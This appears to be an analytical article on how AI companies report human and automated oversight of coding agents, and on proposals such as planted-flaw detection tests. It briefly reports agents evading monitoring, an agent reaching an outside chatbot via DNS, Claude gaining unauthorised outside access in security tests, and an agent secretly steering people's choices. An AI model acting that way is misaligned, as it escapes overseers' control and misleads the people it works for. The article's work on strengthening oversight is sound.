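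The share of all activity that people review is less informative, even though Pistillo and colleagues include it in their summary. They warn that comparisons between human and AI activity have become misleading because agents produce so much. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a famous mathematical problem, and one person reading full-time would need at least 3,500 years to get through the output. At that scale, people can review only a tiny share of the output, however good their review is.

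The summary also says that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity, but the body of the document limits this to "dedicated human safety review", which excludes engineers reading an agent's code before merging it. OpenAI's share is at least ten times as high as Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that OpenAI reviews more, because its figure counts sessions escalated for review, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that a person read.

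### Coverage and volume without detection

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. That summer, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company examining the monitoring system. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR estimated that the system covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic up to 21 July. Both figures may be right, because they are for different months and coding is only part of what agents do. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have a much more favourable impression of the monitoring.

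The researchers also found several new ways to defeat the monitoring. OpenAI told METR that it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked.

A very large search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it reported three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident.

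Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The only direct evidence that the search can detect such incidents is that it found all four known ones. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be more alike than incidents in general.

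### An untested human step

Companies have tested their monitors much more than they have tested the people who read the flags. Apollo Research planted failures in real agent sessions to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review would miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. They quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

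Anthropic does publish one detection figure, for automated rather than human review. *When AI builds itself* reports that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a catch rate for a known set of errors, which most published figures don't provide. But it can't show that automated review is better than human review, because the set contains only bugs that Anthropic's engineers had missed. A fair comparison would also need the bugs that people caught, some of which automated review might have missed, and the false-alarm rate of automated review.

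Another figure in *When AI builds itself* could improve because people check less. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. An AI judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A better agent may well explain the rise, as with the earlier fall in employees' interventions, but less checking would also raise the rate because users would correct fewer mistakes. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If daily review time stayed the same, each line now gets an eighth as much review time as it did in 2024.

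### Fifteen minutes, three minutes, two and a half hours

OpenAI has published the timing of an incident in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues quote the timeline, in which the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, and the run ended 2.5 hours later.

If the 2.5 hours began when the person opened the case, up to 2 hours and 48 minutes passed between the agent's action and the end of the run. Almost 90% of that time came after the person opened the case. A company that reported only the time from flag to review could advertise a three-minute response, which is less than 2% of the total.

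The published times don't explain that delay. The reviewer may have struggled to understand what the agent had done, which would call for a clearer summary, or lacked the authority to stop it, which would call for a change in permissions. The reviewer may also have decided that the agent could safely continue for a while, in which case nothing would need to change. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company documents that reviewers are expected either to dismiss a flag quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. By that standard, this response took five times too long.

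Response times also leave out every incident that the monitor never flagged. Suppose a monitor flags four of ten incidents after 15 minutes each and misses the other six, so its median time to a flag is 15 minutes. A better monitor flags the same four just as quickly and the six harder ones after an hour. Detection rises from 40% to 100%, but the median time also rises, to an hour.

Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That is soon enough to discover a pattern of bad behaviour and retrain the model, but too late to stop a run in progress.

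### What Apollo Research proposes

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a minimum standard for what AI companies disclose. To measure the speed of oversight, they propose adding up three delays: from action to flag, flag to review, and review to fix. They suggest that a government could treat a sudden rise in the total as a sign that reviewers may be overwhelmed. They point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take years.

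That example assumes that a person must read every flag. Anthropic's monitors produce 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would add only 5%, and at the usual rate the filter would send two or three of them to a person. In a real incident, more of the flags would presumably deserve attention, and the company could assign more staff. The example is most useful as a reason to ask what the filter does when many flags are serious at once.

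To measure detection, they propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. That share would be far better evidence than the volumes and response times that companies publish now. It would also reflect gaps in coverage, since some flaws would be in work that no monitor checks.

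Outsiders could learn little about the people from a single combined figure, however. Five of 100 planted flaws would get through whether the monitors caught 95 and people caught none of the rest, or the monitors caught 50 and people caught 45. Pistillo and colleagues say the measure should concentrate on human reviewers, whom they call the last line of defence against what monitors miss. But someone who reads only flagged transcripts never sees the ones the monitors missed. A person can see those flaws only by another route, such as ordinary code review or a random sample of unflagged sessions.

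A company would therefore have to report each step separately and put some transcripts with planted flaws directly into the reviewers' queue. This would be slow at Anthropic's volume, where people read 50 transcripts each week. If 5 of those were planted, it would take about 19 weeks to collect the 96 needed for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The planted transcripts would also displace real ones unless people read more.

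Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how often flaws are caught in real work, since AI models, like people, behave differently when they suspect a test. Publishing the results is also risky because a misaligned agent could learn which kinds of flaw usually get through. The proposal allows companies to avoid this risk by reporting the details confidentially to a government.

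Pistillo and colleagues also propose a test for major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model. The company would slip flawed proposals in among those that agents submit and report how many of the flawed ones people override. In support, they cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. They don't report how often people would have chosen the same option unaided, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent influenced them.

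Apollo Research has a commercial interest in this debate. It is building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents, and stricter disclosure rules could increase demand for its products. Apollo Research (2026) said it expects AI safety to become "a large market". The case for planted flaws doesn't depend on Apollo's word, though, because airports and laboratories have used the method for decades.

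### What outside evaluators can publish

Readers could rely less on the companies' own figures if independent evaluators checked them. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to what its internal risk assessment teams have. METR's recent work shows that both access and the right to publish affect what the public learns.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers, who worked for METR, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather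 than the safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every statement in the report was true. Pistillo and colleagues, citing the review, also report that Anthropic acknowledged there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

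METR had much more access for a later assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. Outsiders can use those conclusions, but they have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check most of the reasoning.

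### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

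Data-protection law in the EU and the UK restricts important decisions about individuals that a machine makes alone. A company can't escape the restrictions by having an employee sign off on every result, because the employee's involvement has to be meaningful. The UK and Dutch regulators consider whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome. The UK regulator has warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output, the decisions may count as fully automated. A high approval rate is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence.

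None of these rules sets a catch rate that reviewers must reach or expressly requires a company to measure one. Article 14 comes closest. It mostly lists what overseers must be able to do, but a company could hardly demonstrate "effective" oversight without some evidence that people notice errors. The rules also have little bearing on agents that write code inside an AI company, because these usually aren't high-risk systems under the Act and don't make decisions about individuals.

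US law already requires detection tests in other fields. Pistillo and colleagues cite the planted images at airports and the test samples that clinical laboratories must analyse correctly or face sanctions. For AI, they find that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require specific information about how research is handed over to agents. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended mandatory reporting of how much AI research is automated. Such reports would show how much work people have handed over, but not how many errors they catch in it.

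### Should rules prescribe how people oversee agents?

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, partly because of how experienced users work. Approving each step also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Anthropic's data strengthen the argument, because only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its API appeared irreversible. If people had to approve them all, more than 99% of their approvals would be for actions that someone could probably undo. Testers also approved most of the commands Anthropic planted, which is another reason to doubt that more prompts would make anyone safer.

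A company could meet Anthropic's preferred standard, that people be in a position to monitor and intervene, by providing a dashboard and a stop button, even if nobody would notice when to step in. Anthropic's evidence that experienced users do notice is that they interrupt more often, but that increase has several other explanations.

A regulator could accept the objection to prescribed clicks and still require evidence of results. Each company would choose its own form of oversight, then use planted errors and random audits to show what share of serious errors it catches and how quickly it stops them. The regulator or an independent auditor should choose the planted errors, since a company could pick easy ones.

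Requiring human approval may still make sense for a few irreversible actions, particularly outside software. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare code before releasing it. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects the shift from approving actions to monitoring them to be slower or to take a different form. There may be no later chance to catch an error in a payment or a change to a patient's treatment, so a person has to check it beforehand. Even then, the rule should come with a test of whether the approvals catch errors.

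### Questions to ask about a published figure

- Does it describe coverage, volume, speed or detection?
- What is it a share of, and which products, teams or kinds of work does it leave out?
- Who or what decided which items people would see, and has anyone checked a sample of the rest?
- How many errors were there to find, and how does the company know?
- How many sound items did reviewers reject?
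- After someone noticed a problem, how long did it take to stop the agent?
- Would the figure look any different if reviewers had approved everything unread?
- Who checked the figure, and what did the company prevent them from publishing?
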